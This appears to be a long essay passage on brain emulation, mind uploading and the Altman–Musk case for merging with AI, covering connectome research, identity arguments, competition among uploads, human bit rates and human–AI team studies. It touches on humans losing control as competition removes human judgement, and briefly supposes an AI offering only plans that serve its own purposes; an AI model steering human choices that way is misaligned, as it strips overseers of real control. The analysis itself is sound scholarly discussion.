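Consent is hardest to judge when the AI takes part in thinking. The lawyer can agree freely to the operation, but ten years later the AI would be helping her decide whether to keep it. Her agreement would then be weak evidence of what she wants, as it would be if she were agreeing with an irresistible persuader. She could guard against this by arranging before the surgery for the AI to be switched off regularly, long enough each time for her to get used to its absence before deciding whether to turn it back on.

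## Whether an uploaded mind continues a person

If surgeons could replace a whole brain with chips, a computer in another city could run the same processes, and the person, if there still was one, would have no body to grow old. Uploading is meant to achieve the same result by copying the brain instead of rebuilding it. Whether the resulting program is the person who was scanned depends first on what the procedure copies.

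### From a brain to a program

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers work to emulate animal brains. They preserve the brain with chemicals after death, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. Software aligns the images and traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. This produces a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which and through how many synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. Modellers then work out how each neuron and synapse behaves and run the resulting model on a computer.

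Chemicals can already preserve the fine structure of a small mammal's brain. But the philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, says we do not know whether cryonics, the storage of dead people at very low temperatures, keeps enough information to reconstruct a working mind.

The hardest step is inferring how each synapse behaves. An image shows a synapse's location and size, but synapses that look similar can act differently, as *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2026) points out. A signal's effect also depends on the channels in the receiving cell's membrane and on chemicals that change the brain's state from moment to moment. Kording and colleagues want to train a model to predict a synapse's behaviour from images of its molecules. The model would have to learn from tissue in which researchers had first measured the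 electrical responses and then imaged the molecules, probably for hundreds of kinds of synapse, and nobody has such a collection. They suggest starting with the retina, where researchers can control the light that goes in and record the signals that come out, and they accept that failure there would mean the whole programme had failed.

Without this step, a program might imitate someone without working as they did. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model an emulation only if it reproduces the processes inside the brain, and a simulation if it only matches the behaviour. A language model trained on a woman's diary would be a simulation. If asked about a childhood holiday she never wrote about, it would probably invent one, whereas an emulation would remember the holiday only if she did. The distinction also matters for people who leave no brain behind. Chalmers suggests that a superintelligent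 AI might rebuild them from videos, letters, medical scans and their friends' testimony. The reconstruction could convince their family even if most of its memories were invented.

### What researchers have mapped and run

| Nervous system or sample | Neurons | Synapses | State of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | Several thousand | Complete |
| Fruit fly, brain and nerve cord | 172,433 | 35.7 million | Complete enough to run as a model |
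| Mouse cortex, one cubic millimetre | About 120,000 | 523 million | Traced by software, partly corrected by people |
| Human cortex, about one cubic millimetre | About 16,000 cells identified | – | 104 neurons fully corrected |
| Whole human brain | About 86 billion | – | None |

The fly count comes from *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, in which Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) examined how much of an animal's behaviour follows from its wiring alone. They turned the wiring map of one female fly into a network of simple model neurons, each of which adds up its inputs and fires when the total is high enough. They took every setting from an earlier model without tuning any. They then connected the network to a simulated body, so that smells and approaching objects drove the sensory neurons and the motor neurons moved the body's legs.

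The simulated fly found its way round walls to 95 per cent of the odour sources in nine arenas. When the team shuffled which neurons connected to which, keeping the number of connections the same, it reached 18 per cent. When they instead switched off its senses and replayed the original fly's leg commands, it reached only 2 per cent. So the behaviour depended on both the real wiring and sensory feedback.

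Minnick and colleagues tested 15 pathways whose function biologists already know, and seven behaved as they should. In the escape reflex, the signal didn't reach the muscles because that link is largely electrical in a real fly, and the map records only chemical synapses. A steering neuron that makes a real fly turn left made the simulated fly turn right. Any smell activated 68 per cent of the cells that encode odours, compared with 5 to 10 per cent in a living fly, and two different smells produced nearly the same pattern. The team could bring the share of active cells into the normal range by cutting the strength of one class of synapse to 15 per cent of its original value.

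A mistake like that in a human upload might leave someone unable to tell their children's faces apart, even if every connection in the scan was correct.

The chief executive of the start-up Eon Systems announced that the company had "uploaded a fruit fly" after it released a video of a virtual fly walking, grooming and looking for banana beside an animation of its brain. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* disputes this, as does *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, from Carboncopies, a nonprofit that promotes brain emulation. Two weeks after the announcement, another group used deep learning to make a network based on a worm's connectome drive a fly's body, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. Since training can make a fly's body walk even with a worm's connectome, lifelike movement is poor evidence that a simulation has reproduced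 the fly's brain.

A human brain has about 500,000 times as many neurons as Minnick's fly. A complete map would require roughly 1.4 million samples the size of the cubic millimetre of human cortex. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the images would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, over 2,000 times as much as images of a mouse brain. The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first roundworm to about $100 for recent zebrafish larvae, but at $100 each, reconstructing a human brain's 86 billion neurons would still cost $8.6 trillion.

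Prices may keep falling. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* cites an earlier estimate that human correction alone would cost $7 billion to $21 billion for a mouse brain. Its author once found brain emulation absurd but now sees a path to it because of recent breakthroughs. Computing power is not an obstacle for small brains, since *FPGAFly* (2026) describes a fly network of 166,700 neurons running on a single chip. In May 2026, the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* put fly and zebrafish emulations three to eight years away and a human one a few decades away. AI could shorten those timelines, but researchers would still have to run the living-tissue experiments that Kording and colleagues call for.

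*How close are we to a digital twin human brain*, a recent review from the University of Warwick, describes mapping every synapse in a human brain as far beyond what is technically or economically feasible. It proposes combining detailed microscopy of small regions, statistics about cell types and circuits, and an MRI scan of the individual. Such a model of your brain might be very useful for testing a drug, but it would not be an upload of you, because averages from other people would fill in most of the connections that hold your memories.

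### Three ways to upload someone

If the technology eventually works, a destructive upload would follow the procedure researchers now use on animals, so the brain would be sliced before the program started. A nondestructive upload would scan the brain in enough detail to upload it while leaving the person alive. Chalmers wrote that no such scanner was on the horizon, and nothing researchers have built since comes close.

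In a gradual upload, tiny robots would enter a living brain and attach to individual neurons. Each robot would learn how its neuron responded to every input, take over its job, and pass the work to a computer by radio. At one neuron a second, this would take about 2,700 years. To finish in 100 months, the robots would have to replace about 330 neurons every second without the patient noticing.

### Whether the program would have experiences

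Someone who hopes to wake up as an upload needs the upload to be conscious. Some philosophers think consciousness is essentially biological, so no program could have it. Functionalists think it depends on how a system's parts affect one another, whatever they are made of. Chalmers leans towards functionalism. He admits that nobody knows how silicon could produce experience, but adds that nobody knows how neurons do it either.

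Chalmers's main argument uses gradual uploading, in which robots replace a man's neurons one at a time with components that respond exactly as the neurons did. His behaviour cannot change, so he still describes the red of the sunset and insists that he feels fine. If he ends up with no experiences, they must have vanished either suddenly or gradually. A sudden loss would mean that replacing a single neuron ended a full inner life. A gradual loss would mean that at some point he saw only grey while sincerely believing that he saw red, even though his reasoning was sound. Chalmers finds both hard to believe. He concludes that the man would remain conscious throughout, and that a complete upload would therefore be conscious too.

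People can be badly wrong about their own experience. Some patients blinded by brain damage insist that they can see. But they walk into furniture, and the damage explains their mistake. The man in Chalmers's story catches every ball and has no damage that would explain his mistake, so the comparison weakens Chalmers's argument without refuting it. We also judge what is plausible from cases in which losing an experience changes what people do, and the story rules out any such change.

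The philosopher John Searle objected to this approach by pointing out that a computer simulation of a storm doesn't get anyone wet. Chalmers replies that some things do survive simulation, since a simulated computer really computes. They disagree about whether consciousness is more like wetness or more like computing. Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, ties consciousness to the physical connections within a system. Ordinary computers would therefore have almost no consciousness, whatever program they ran, but chips wired like a brain might have a great deal. If the theory is right, a man could remain conscious while chips replaced his neurons in place, then lose consciousness when a conventional computer took over the chips' work, even though his behavior would stay the same.

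Neuroscientists do not agree either. Ila Fiete of MIT's McGovern Institute thinks it could be possible to transfer consciousness. Chalmers predicts that most people will accept uploading once their friends and relatives have had parts of their brains replaced and seem normal. He is probably right, but as with Schneider's chips, seeming normal would not prove that someone was still conscious. A society could therefore upload itself with everyone's approval and leave no one conscious.

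### Chalmers's case for going slowly

Even if an upload is conscious, it might be a different person, as a perfect twin would be. Chalmers argues that this risk is smallest if the change is gradual. Suppose that each month surgeons replace another 1 per cent of Dave's brain with a circuit that does the same job. After the first operation he is surely still Dave. Each later operation also seems to preserve him, because it is hard to see how replacing 1 per cent could turn him into someone new. If he remains the same person from each month to the next, then the patient after 100 months, who has no neurons left, is Dave.

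Each step affects a different part of Dave's brain and leaves its function unchanged, unlike enhancement, where small changes might add up because every step can wear away the same trait. Someone who denies that Dave survives would have to say either that one operation kills him or that he dies gradually. Chalmers replies that brains replace their matter over the years anyway, so anyone who thinks Dave is slowly dying should worry about ordinary life too.

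Now suppose the surgeons work faster. If Dave survives an upload that takes 100 months, he should survive one that takes a day, and it is hard to say why a few seconds would be too fast. At the extreme, the machine replaces his whole brain at once, which is a destructive upload. Wiley and Koene (2015) argue in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* that the two methods preserve identity equally well, so it is a mistake to prefer the slow one.

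A person who is certain that the instant procedure kills Dave could use that equivalence to conclude that the slow one kills him too, only less noticeably, or could deny that the two are equivalent. Most people say that a ship remains the same ship if its crew replaces the planks one by one, but that a duplicate built after the original is burned is a new ship. The intermediate stages might matter for people too, since old and new parts work together in a single mind during a gradual upload but never do so in a destructive one. Chalmers thinks this is the pessimist's best reply. He leans towards optimism about destructive uploading, but says he would hesitate before trying it and would happily choose the gradual method.

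Going slowly does not satisfy animalists, because the living organism would stay behind and die when someone disposed of the body.

### Two people with one past

Now suppose a scanner copies Dave's brain without harming it. Dave gets up from the table, and a program with his memories starts running. Chalmers calls them BioDave and DigiDave. Both remember Dave's wedding and think they are married. It seems obvious that BioDave is the husband and DigiDave is a copy. But the program would be exactly the same if the scanner had destroyed Dave's brain, so it is hard to see why DigiDave would be more than a copy in that case.

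One answer is that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to him. DigiDave would then be Dave if the brain was gone and a copy if it was not. But this makes DigiDave's identity depend on events that change nothing about him. If a power cut in the operating theatre killed BioDave a moment after the scan, DigiDave would become Dave.

BioDave and DigiDave also cannot both strictly be Dave, since BioDave may later have a headache that DigiDave does not. Parfit's answer to the divided-brain case applies here too, so Dave's relation to each of them contains what matters in survival. Chalmers regards this as the optimist's best reply, though he finds it awkward when both claim Dave's house.

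Defenders of branching identity hold that a person's consciousness can continue in more than one body at once, as long as each branch keeps at least half of the original psychological structure. They base this threshold on brain surgery. People who lose one hemisphere still seem to be themselves. When surgeons cut most of the connections between the hemispheres to treat epilepsy, some tests suggest that two streams of consciousness result, and there is no good reason to call only one of them the patient.

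An advantage of the view is that it gives the same verdict whatever happens to the other branch. Its critics reply that Parfit already explains these cases without stretching the word "identity". The philosopher David Lewis avoided the problem by supposing that two people had shared one body all along and parted at the split. *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature* rejects his account and instead treats a person more like a novel than a single printed copy of it. A novel is a type, and each printed copy is a token of that type. Walker, in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, uses the same distinction to argue that an upload loses the token but saves the type, and that the trade may be worthwhile.

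Goldwater argues in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that uploading can work only if minds are abstract, in which case a person could have many instances, as a book has many copies. He adds that a mind is one particular thing under the leading theories of identity, so people who defend those theories cannot consistently believe in uploading.

The comparison with books is less comforting for a copy that is about to be destroyed. Suppose BioDave is dying of cancer and undergoes a nondestructive upload. Before the scan, he may have reason to look forward to DigiDave's life. Afterwards, his family can talk to DigiDave, but BioDave is still dying. DigiDave will not remember the weeks since the scan or feel BioDave's pain, and BioDave has as much reason to fear dying as he had before.

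Philosophers are divided on these questions. In a 2009 survey that Chalmers cites, 38 per cent leaned towards saying that people would survive if a machine destroyed them and rebuilt them out of new matter, and 31 per cent said that they would die. In the 2020 edition, which included a question about uploading itself, roughly 54 per cent leaned towards death and 27 per cent towards survival.

### A society of uploads

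Even if every upload were the same person as the human who was scanned, humanity might not survive in a world of uploads. Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes such a world, populated by emulations, or "ems". Because companies can easily copy a trained worker, they choose a few hundred exceptionally productive people and copy them in huge numbers. Competition among the copies drives wages down to about the cost of running an em. Most ems work for most of their waking hours, often much faster than a human could, and many exist for only a few hours to finish one task before they end or retire.

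Hanson thinks brain emulations would still be human. They would have friends, fall in love and remember childhoods on Earth, and they could enjoy virtual luxuries at little cost. He assumes brain software will long remain too complicated to redesign, so engineers could make only small tweaks. This assumption makes his forecast a fairly mild version of the danger.

Selection could change such a population a great deal without altering a single mind. Take two faithful uploads, Ana and Ben, who are equally skilled. Ana works whenever she is awake. Ben spends a tenth of his day talking to old friends. Each uses their earnings to pay for more copies, so Ben can afford nine for every ten of Ana's. After n rounds of copying, the ratio of Anas to Bens is

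(10 ÷ 9)ⁿ

Ana's copies outnumber Ben's by about 3 to 1 after ten rounds, 100 to 1 after 44 and more than 37,000 to 1 after 100. If a round takes a month, Ben's way of life has almost vanished in under four years, even though he has not given up his friends and Ana has not become any colder. Bostrom's fear that competition could eliminate friendship and play applies to enhanced humans too, but the change would be slower because each generation would take 30 years.

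Editing would speed up the drift. An employer could make a thousand copies of an accountant, change each one slightly, keep the one that closed the most accounts, and repeat the process from that copy. One change might reduce her boredom and another her homesickness. Every version would remember the same childhood and might sincerely say that she was still herself. After enough rounds, she could still have all her memories but no longer want things she used to enjoy, such as going to birthday parties.

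The choice of the first people to upload would therefore matter a great deal. Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, expect uploads to evolve or be modified quickly into superintelligences, and compare the choice to deciding what sort of god we would like. They want volunteers aged 21 to 65 who dislike conflict, care about other people's welfare and have little interest in power, and they would exclude the researchers' own families. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* raises the concern that an uploaded human would be very powerful and also cut off from humanity. But a careful committee could choose only the first upload. In Hanson's economy, employers would choose most of the later ones, and would select for output rather than kindness.

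Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, asks who would own the computers that run uploaded minds, and expects the rich to keep everyone else out. Torres also predicts that uploads would swap memories and traits so freely that they would merge into a hive mind, and calls them a new species of "digital posthumans". Ownership matters because whoever controls the hardware can pause, copy or delete the people on it. The hive mind is less certain. Uploads might refuse to share their memories, and nobody knows how to translate a memory from one brain to another, since each brain stores memories in a different pattern of connections.

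A society of uploads could keep the original scans, which would give it a safeguard that enhanced families lack. Every few years it could run a fresh copy of one of its founders, show her how people lived now and ask whether she recognised them. Laws could also limit copying and forbid editing a mind without its consent. These measures would help only if the uploads in charge still cared what the founder thought. Each fresh copy would also be a person, woken among strangers to do a job.

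### Uploading on the six tests

| Test | Scan that destroys the brain | Copy that leaves the original alive | Neuron-by-neuron replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | Disputed | Passes, because the original lives on | Passes if Chalmers is right about consciousness and identity |
| Personal identity | Disputed | Passes for the original, disputed for the copy | Has the best case, though animalists reject it |
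| Lineage | Passes if copying a person counts as altering one | Passes for the copy on the same condition | Passes, because every step alters a living person |
| Inheritance of values | Passes at first if the copy is accurate, but selection and editing may undo it | The same | The same |
| Control | Depends on who owns the computers | Originals keep it unless the copies outcompete them | Depends on who owns the computers |
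| Consent | Can pass for the person scanned | Can pass for the original, but is doubtful for the copy | Can pass, and the patient can stop partway |

The copy's consent is doubtful even though DigiDave remembers signing the form. Dave may have signed it expecting to get up from the table and go home, which DigiDave did not do. Feygin and colleagues ask whether a volunteer could withdraw an upload once it was running as a separate individual. If DigiDave is a person, BioDave has no more right to delete him than to have a twin brother killed, so BioDave would have to decide before the scan, for someone who did not yet exist.

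## Whether merging lets people keep up with AI

Uploading appeals mainly to people who want to outlive their bodies. Sam Altman and Elon Musk give a more urgent reason to merge with machines. They think AI will soon surpass anyone who doesn't.

### The argument in four premises

In his short 2017 essay *The Merge*, Altman argued that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, so humans and AI should become one team whose members care about each other. Otherwise, he expected humanity to create digital intelligence and then fade into a side branch of evolution. He thought the merge had already begun, because phones directed what people did and search engines determined what they thought. TechRadar quotes him writing in 2025 that "the merge happens slowly".

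Musk worries more about speed. *Wiring the Brain for AI* quotes his prediction that "even under a benign AI, we will be left behind" and his promise that a fast brain interface would give people "the option to go along for the ride". Fortune reports his view that merging is the only way to keep up. He blames what he calls a bandwidth problem, which is that people communicate with computers slowly because they have to use their fingers.

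Together, the two men's arguments have four premises:

1. AI that far exceeds human abilities is coming.
2. People who do not merge with it will lose out to it.
3. Merging will give people its abilities.
4. The merged being will still be us.

If all four are true, merging is a way for humanity to avoid replacement. But the same kind of merger has to make both the third and fourth premises true, and Altman uses the word loosely. He counts both plugging electrodes into our brains and becoming "really close friends with a chatbot" as merging. A woman whose best friend is a chatbot is still herself, but she hasn't acquired its abilities. If AI components replaced most of her brain, the result might have those abilities, but philosophers would disagree about whether it was her.

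### Whether AI will outrun people who do not merge

Altman supports the first premise by arguing that science eventually achieves whatever physics allows, and that only arrogance makes people think nothing could be smarter than they are. This is a good reason to believe superhuman AI is possible, but a weaker reason to believe nobody can stop it, since governments sometimes prevent things that physics allows. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues that effective limits would require unprecedented surveillance and coercion, and suggests that people will probably take the risk of building it instead. If so, the first premise holds because people won't accept the measures needed to stop superhuman AI.

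The second premise depends on what losing out means. Bostrom distinguishes two ways one kind of being can outcompete another. The losers may run out of resources and die out, or they may survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the world's population and wealth shrinks. Altman seems to fear something like the first, but his argument assumes that AI will want to dominate the planet, which depends on what goals its makers give it and whether alignment succeeds. Musk's remark about benign AI fits the second better. Being slower than a benign machine doesn't in itself harm people, who still enjoy chess even though a phone can beat them. But they would have less and less influence over what happens.

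Both men also overlook the AIs that don't merge with anybody. If a million people merged with AI systems, other systems would remain unmerged, and the merged people would have to compete with them. Altman's single team would have to include every powerful AI. Otherwise, merging helps people keep up only if a human joined to an AI can match an AI on its own.

### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A skilled typist types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. Each character of English text carries only about one bit, because a reader can usually guess the next letter, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister ignore how hard she hits the keys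 and when she blinks, because neither changes the text.

If Musk were right that fingers slow people down, people should be much faster at tasks that don't use them. Competitors in blindfolded speedcubing study a Rubik's cube, put on a blindfold and then solve it. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so memorizing one means taking in about 65 bits. A champion did this in about 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second, and took only slightly longer to make the moves.

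| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Playing the video game StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising an object in half a second | 30–50 |

Our senses take in about a billion bits per second, but we seem to use only a tiny part of this to decide what to do. Zheng and Meister call the feeling that our inner life runs much faster than our speech "the Musk illusion". In the next second a person could have any one of about a thousand thoughts, which makes it seem as if she could have them all at once. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second however many electrodes connected them, and suggest that he use a telephone instead.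 The Intrinsic Perspective's *Neuralink's grand vision isn't scientifically supported* also concludes that telepathy with machines would be a rather useless product.

### Objections to the estimate

The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski object that the limit does not apply to the unconscious control of movement. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model*, report their argument that this control engages most of the neurons in the nervous system and carries most of a person's information. Matt Angle of Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, gives a rough figure in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. If 14 groups of joints can each take ten positions, and we check them ten times a second, describing someone's posture takes

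14 × log₂(10) × 10 ≈ 465 bits per second

The objection is sound, but it matters little to whether people can keep up with AI. Running a laboratory or drafting a treaty takes deliberate choices, to which balance and posture contribute almost nothing. Sauerbrei himself calls the findings "airtight" for conscious tasks, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study estimating the human brain’s information* (2025).

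Angle also objects that the number leaves out most of what an experience is like. He imagines a carnival game in which a player shoots a basketball into the left hoop when a screen shows a cat and the right hoop when it shows a dog. Each picture calls for a one-bit decision, but the player also sees the animal, feels the ball and corrects his aim. A paralysed player could play through a simple interface and a robot, but would miss nearly all the fun. This is a good reason to build better implants for patients, but it doesn't suggest that anyone could decide faster. Angle accepts that the estimate undermines hopes of using brain interfaces to transcend the body, and his concession is somewhat more credible because his company would benefit from those hopes.

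A more promising objection is that all these measurements come from people using ordinary bodies. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, allows that a faster stream of plans or meanings might exist inside the brain, where no experiment has measured it, but doubts that it is faster by orders of magnitude. Mammal brains grew several thousandfold in volume over evolution, but their rhythms kept much the same frequencies, perhaps because the muscles they controlled worked at much the same speed. An implant that read earlier stages of thought would also pick up words the user was only considering and actions she was about to cancel, so she would still have to choose, and from more candidates.

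The exact figure is uncertain. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* puts the capacity of cognitive control, a narrower ability, at 3 to 4 bits per second. But a home internet connection of 100 megabits per second is two million times as fast as even 50 bits per second.

People's low bit rate limits how often they can intervene in what a machine does, but not how much each intervention matters. Ten bits are enough to choose one plan out of 1,024, and one bit is enough to approve a merger between companies or start a war. Zheng and Meister point out that a paralysed woman could use two or three words to have a robot bring her a beer if the robot could predict the rest of what she wanted.

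### A slow part in a fast system

Suppose an engineer who has merged with an AI does a job that would take an unaided person 2,000 hours, about a working year. One per cent of the work consists of decisions that only she may make, and her AI does the rest 1,000 times faster than she could. Her part takes 20 hours and the AI's part takes just under two, so they finish in about 22 hours, compared with two hours for an AI working alone.

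More generally, let h be the share of the work that must pass through the human part, and let k be the number of times faster that the AI does everything else. If the whole job used to take one unit of time, the human part still takes h and the rest now takes (1 − h)/k. The total speed-up is therefore

1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. With h at 1 per cent and k at 1,000, it gives a speed-up of about 91.

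| Share that passes through the human | Speed-up if the AI is 1,000 times faster | Speed-up if the AI is 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 10 |
| 1% | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 999 |
| 0.01% | 909 | 9,901 |
| None | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

The speed-up cannot exceed 1/h, so better AI widens the gap between the engineer and a system with no human part. A better implant would let her convey her decisions faster, but she would still take as long to reach them. To stay within 10 per cent of the speed of an AI 1,000 times faster than she is, she could spend only about 13 minutes on a year's work.

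If she thought while the AI worked, the speed-up would rise slightly, from 91 to 100. She could also divide her decisions among a hundred colleagues, each of whom would need only 12 minutes. This would be more like a committee than a merger, and it would raise the speed-up to about 917 only if the decisions did not depend on one another.

The formula also assumes that everyone's work is equally good. If the engineer's 20 hours produced a much better bridge, clients might wait for it. So it matters whether people improve the work of an AI that is better than they are.

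### Human–computer chess teams

Chess players have been testing this since the 1990s. After Garry Kasparov lost to Deep Blue in 1997, he proposed a form of chess in which each player consults a computer. He played the first match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in June 1998, according to History of Information's *The First "Advanced" or "Freestyle" or "Centaur" Human & Computer Chess Event*. The six-game match ended 3–3, according to *The Rise and Fall*, and Kasparov won the tie-break.

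For some years the human partners helped by telling the program which lines to examine more deeply and guiding it through endgames that required a long-term plan. Althöfer found in several experiments that an amateur could improve programs much stronger than himself by more than a full class of playing strength. In 2005 the correspondence player Arno Nickel, a promoter of computer-assisted chess, won two games and drew a third against Hydra, then the most powerful chess computer in the world, in a match that took many months.

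The programs kept improving while their human partners didn't. According to the Internet Chess Club (2025), programs became far stronger than any human, and the real contest became one between programs. You On AI Field Guide's *The Chess Complementarity Shift* says that teams of humans and programs led for about fifteen years, and that human participation had become counterproductive by around 2015. The date is uncertain, partly because judging old games requires a chess program, and the choice of program can favour one side. University at Buffalo's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* notes that an earlier comparison judged teams using Rybka, a program whose earlier versions many of those teams had used. The direction of the change is much clearer, because once a program evaluates nearly every position better than its human partner, overruling it is usually a mistake.

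Chess is a special case, however, because its rules define winning, so the players only have to find the moves. A government has to decide what makes a policy good as well as find good policies.

### Experiments on people working with AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, covering many other tasks. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well they did together, which gave 370 comparisons. The results below are in Hedges' g, which measures the difference between two averages in standard deviations. A positive number means the combination did better.

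| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Combination against humans alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where humans were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than humans | −0.54 |
| The same, in tasks that required a decision | −0.27 |
| The same, in tasks that required creating something | +0.19, not statistically significant |

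On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the teams did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. In one study, people asked to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. When the same study asked them to identify birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. A person made the final decision in nearly all the experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI at the wrong moments.

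Superhuman AI would be better than people at nearly everything, so merged people would usually be in the position of the volunteers who judged hotel reviews. When experimenters displayed the AI's confidence or explained its reasoning, the team's performance did not change significantly, so an implant that let people feel the AI's confidence might not help either.

The results do not rule out better ways of combining people and machines. Only three of the experiments gave each side its own part of the task in advance, and the small average gain they found could have been chance. A later study had more success by pooling the opinions of several people and several AIs. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that these mixed groups beat both doctors and AI systems across over 40,000 diagnoses for more than 2,100 realistic cases. People and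 machines made different kinds of mistakes, which tended to cancel out.

That is a good argument for keeping doctors involved, but a poor one for merging them with AI. If an implant put the AI's diagnosis into each doctor's mind before she formed her own, the doctors would start to make the AI's mistakes and the benefit would shrink. The benefit would also shrink as the AI made fewer mistakes.

### Slow or optional

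If important work still has to pass through the human part of a merged system, the system will be slower than AI alone. If it doesn't, the system can work just as well without the human part, and competition will favour systems that leave it out.

This can happen without anyone wanting it. Suppose two law firms employ lawyers who have merged with AI. One firm has them think through every clause of a contract. The other has them consider only the clauses that its AI marks as doubtful, so it finishes sooner and charges less. Clients move to the second firm, and the first copies its method to survive. A few years later, the AI marks almost nothing as doubtful, and a third firm opens without any lawyers.

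Such a process could end in what Bostrom calls the "Mindless Outsourcers" scenario, in which people have uploaded themselves and engineers have learned to separate mental abilities into modules. An upload who finds arithmetic tedious rents an arithmetic module. Later she hires one to put her thoughts into words, then another to scan her goals and manage her life. Uploads who prefer to do their own thinking are less efficient, and over time they lose out to rivals who outsource it. The result could be a society with great wealth and intricate machinery but no conscious beings left to benefit.

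Merged people could follow the same path without uploading, by letting their AI take over one ability after another. Bostrom accepts that language, planning and arithmetic might work best together in something like a human mind, but he sees no strong reason to expect this once engineers can design minds without the constraints of biological neurons.

He also considers whether play and art might survive because they are useful for showing off. A peacock's tail is a burden that only a healthy bird can bear, so peahens can treat it as a sign of fitness. A merged person might likewise write poetry to show that she had ability to spare. But in a technologically advanced society, an auditor might inspect her mind directly and certify her abilities, making such displays unnecessary.

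### Supplying goals instead of speed

The best answer to the dilemma is that people could decide what the work is for without doing a fixed share of it. A patient decides whether to have an operation, and her surgeon's greater skill doesn't entitle him to decide for her. Shareholders and voters also direct people who know much more than they do. If human authority over goals works like this, it doesn't depend on people being better at the task, so the evidence from chess and the laboratory doesn't undermine it.

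The slowness of human thought isn't a serious obstacle to choosing among constitutions or budgets either. At 10 bits per second, an hour of deliberation produces 36,000 bits, which is plenty for such a choice, though far too little to supervise every step of an AI's work.

One difficulty is that people usually discover what they want by looking at particular results, and a fast AI may produce thousands before they have looked at one. Another is that the AI would draw up the options. Someone who picks one of 1,024 plans has little control if all of them serve the AI's purposes. She would need trustworthy ways to ask for alternatives and to find out what a plan would do.

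If people can overcome these difficulties, though, they have less reason to merge. A patient can refuse an operation without knowing everything her surgeon knows. People who could set AI's goals through speech, law and elections would not have to keep up with it to avoid replacement, so the second premise of the keep-up argument would be false for them. An implant might still help them understand their options, but they would not need it to stay in charge.

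### Uploads and faster human parts

Merged people are slow because part of them is biological, but an upload could run faster than a brain. If the human part ran s times faster than usual, the speed-up would become

1 / (h/s + (1 − h)/k)

If s and k are both 1,000, the total is 1,000 whatever share of the work the human does. The engineer could make all her own decisions and still finish in two hours. This fully solves the arithmetic problem and explains why the fast workers in Hanson's world of uploads can keep up with their computers.

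Uploads might still not be able to compete with AI built from scratch. An upload would think one thought at a time, as the original brain did, and would spend computing power reproducing circuits that evolved to control a body. If an AI built from scratch could do the same work on a thousandth of the hardware, its owners could run a thousand AIs for the price of one upload. Engineers could make the upload more efficient by changing its mind, but each change would raise Bostrom's worry about outsourcing again.

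Uploading may also come too late. Human brain emulation may still be decades away, and Musk and Altman want people to merge with AI because they expect superhuman AI much sooner. An AI could speed up the research, but people would have to stay in control of that AI without the help of uploading until the research succeeded.

### Rules that restrain competition

Competition removes the human part only if people let it. Societies already ban some profitable practices, such as child labour, and they could protect human judgement in the same way. Banning mental outsourcing outright would be expensive, because outsourcing would be efficient for many tasks. Bostrom prefers to tax it and subsidise minds that keep consciousness and the enjoyment of life. People could then use outsourcing where it was most valuable, and minds like ours would still have a secure place.

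He doubts that the market would do this on its own. Efficient minds might rob the others or persuade governments to favour them. People's descendants might stop caring about friendship or art. Even if everyone wanted these things to survive, each person might leave others to pay for them. He also rejects trying to prevent ruthlessly competitive minds from appearing, because some people alive today would gladly give up their leisure and copy themselves as often as they could.

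The rules would also have to apply everywhere. If one country required human judgement in every important decision and its rivals didn't, the rivals would grow faster and might eventually dominate it. The country might see this coming and abandon its rules long before then. The worldwide coordination that Bostrom considers necessary would therefore require a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker at the highest level. This could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance or even a shared, self-enforcing moral code. It could interfere very little in daily life, as long as it prevented anyone from restarting the race.

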